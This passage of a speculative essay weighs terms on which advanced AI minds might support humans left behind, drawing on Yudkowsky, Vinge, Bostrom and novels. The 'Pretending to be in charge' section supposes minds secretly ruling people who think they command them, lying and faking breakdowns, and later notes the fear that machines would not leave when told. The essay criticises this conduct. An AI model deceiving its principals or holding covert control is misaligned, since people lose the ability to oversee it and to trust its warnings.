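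Yudkowsky's alternative could produce a gap of its own. A reader pointed out that somebody among six billion people will want to grow very quickly, and will soon be a greater mind on everyone else's playing field. Yudkowsky suggested that time might run at different speeds for different people, so that the slow would not fall behind. Another reader told Yudkowsky to live where he was needed, but asked to live in the Culture themselves. Hanson complained that the essay reported Yudkowsky's intuitions, which seemed to differ greatly from most people's, without arguing for them. The complaint is fair, but many people who lose their jobs miss being useful as well as being paid, so the wish to be needed can't be very rare.

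### Pretending to be in charge

Advanced minds might try to meet this need by letting people believe they were in control. Vinge did not say whether the people left behind would know that they only appeared to control their "godlike slaves."

If they knew, there would be no deception. The British know that the King doesn't choose the government, though ministers still act in his name. People could likewise give orders to enormously powerful servants, knowing that the servants would politely decline some of them.

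If people didn't know the minds were in charge, the minds would have to lie more and more. Sooner or later somebody would order them to do something terrible, such as destroying a rival town. They could obey, refuse and reveal that they were in charge, or fake a breakdown. After enough breakdowns, people would get suspicious. People who thought they were in control would also see no reason to keep farms in case the minds left, and they couldn't agree to an arrangement they didn't know about.

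The lie would also undermine later warnings. If people discovered that their protectors had deceived them for a century out of kindness, they would have to assume a high value of f from then on, and might stay where they were the next time the protectors reported a gamma-ray burst.

### A good life without being needed

Bostrom addresses the worry about usefulness in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. He accepts that the loss would go well beyond jobs. Machines might also be better at bringing up children or choosing what someone would enjoy, and a pill might replace exercise, so even much of what people do in their free time would lose its practical point. He still thinks life could be very good.

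He gives several reasons for this. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, as people already do when they go dancing. They could set themselves artificial purposes, like a climber who walks up a mountain that has a cable car. They could also have purposes that come from their ties to other people and traditions. For example, if a father wants his daughter to sing at his birthday, hiring a better singer wouldn't give him what he wants.

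The last ground is the best answer to Yudkowsky because it separates being needed for what one produces from mattering to somebody. For example, no Mind can take the place of the bride's oldest friend at a wedding. Artificial purposes are a less convincing answer, since Yudkowsky had already objected that the Culture's elaborate games have no lasting consequences. But people can give a game consequences, for instance by agreeing that the town will accept whatever hall its own builders manage to put up.

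Those left behind would have fewer of these goods than Bostrom's utopians. He supposes that people could cure boredom directly by reshaping their own minds, but someone who refused enhancement would have to put up with it. After a departure like the one in *The Harvest*, those left behind might also have lost most of the people they mattered to. A crowded, talkative village could lead a good life on supplies from machines, but a man alone with a Helper would probably find it much harder, even with the same supplies.

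Bostrom's reply does little to address the practical worry. People can be happy and still depend on one supplier that nobody can replace, and the happier they are, the less likely they are to practise skills, such as ploughing, that they would need if the help stopped.

### Three sets of terms

Advanced minds could help only when people asked, protect them only in emergencies, or provide for them completely.

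| Terms | What they protect | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| On request only | Independence, skills and the right to refuse | Harm from dangers that nobody knew to ask about |
| Emergency protection | Survival, and with it the chance to choose later | Interference by minds that define "emergency" too broadly |
| Full provision | Health, comfort and the lives of children | Lost skills, quiet control and collapse if supplies stop |

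Giving help only on request suits people who have refused contact, as some isolated peoples have, because they can decline by not asking. It also partly solves the credibility problem, since people are less suspicious of something they asked for. But if a mayor has the only transmitter, he can ask for medicine and give it only to his supporters. The minds could reduce this risk by letting anyone call, though they would then have to decide what to do when neighbours asked for opposite things.

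Emergency protection works best when it requires nothing from the people it protects. Minds that deflect an asteroid don't have to convince anyone it was coming. In *Diaspora*, the polis citizens can't stop the gamma-ray burst, so they can save only those who believe them. Protection can also make people careless, as when a town builds on a flood plain because flooding has always been prevented. If the left behind agreed to a narrow definition of an emergency while they could still bargain, it would limit both carelessness and interference. The definition might cover threats to the whole population but exclude bad harvests, unless people asked for food.

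Full provision is easiest to justify for people who can't yet manage without it. Someone who walks out of a bobble into an empty city needs food that evening, and ten people in Buchanan can't run a power station. The providers could teach people to grow food and repair the pumps while still supplying food and keeping the pumps running, then reduce this help on a timetable that people could extend. The machines would have to be willing to leave when told to, which the character in *The Harvest* fears they will never do.
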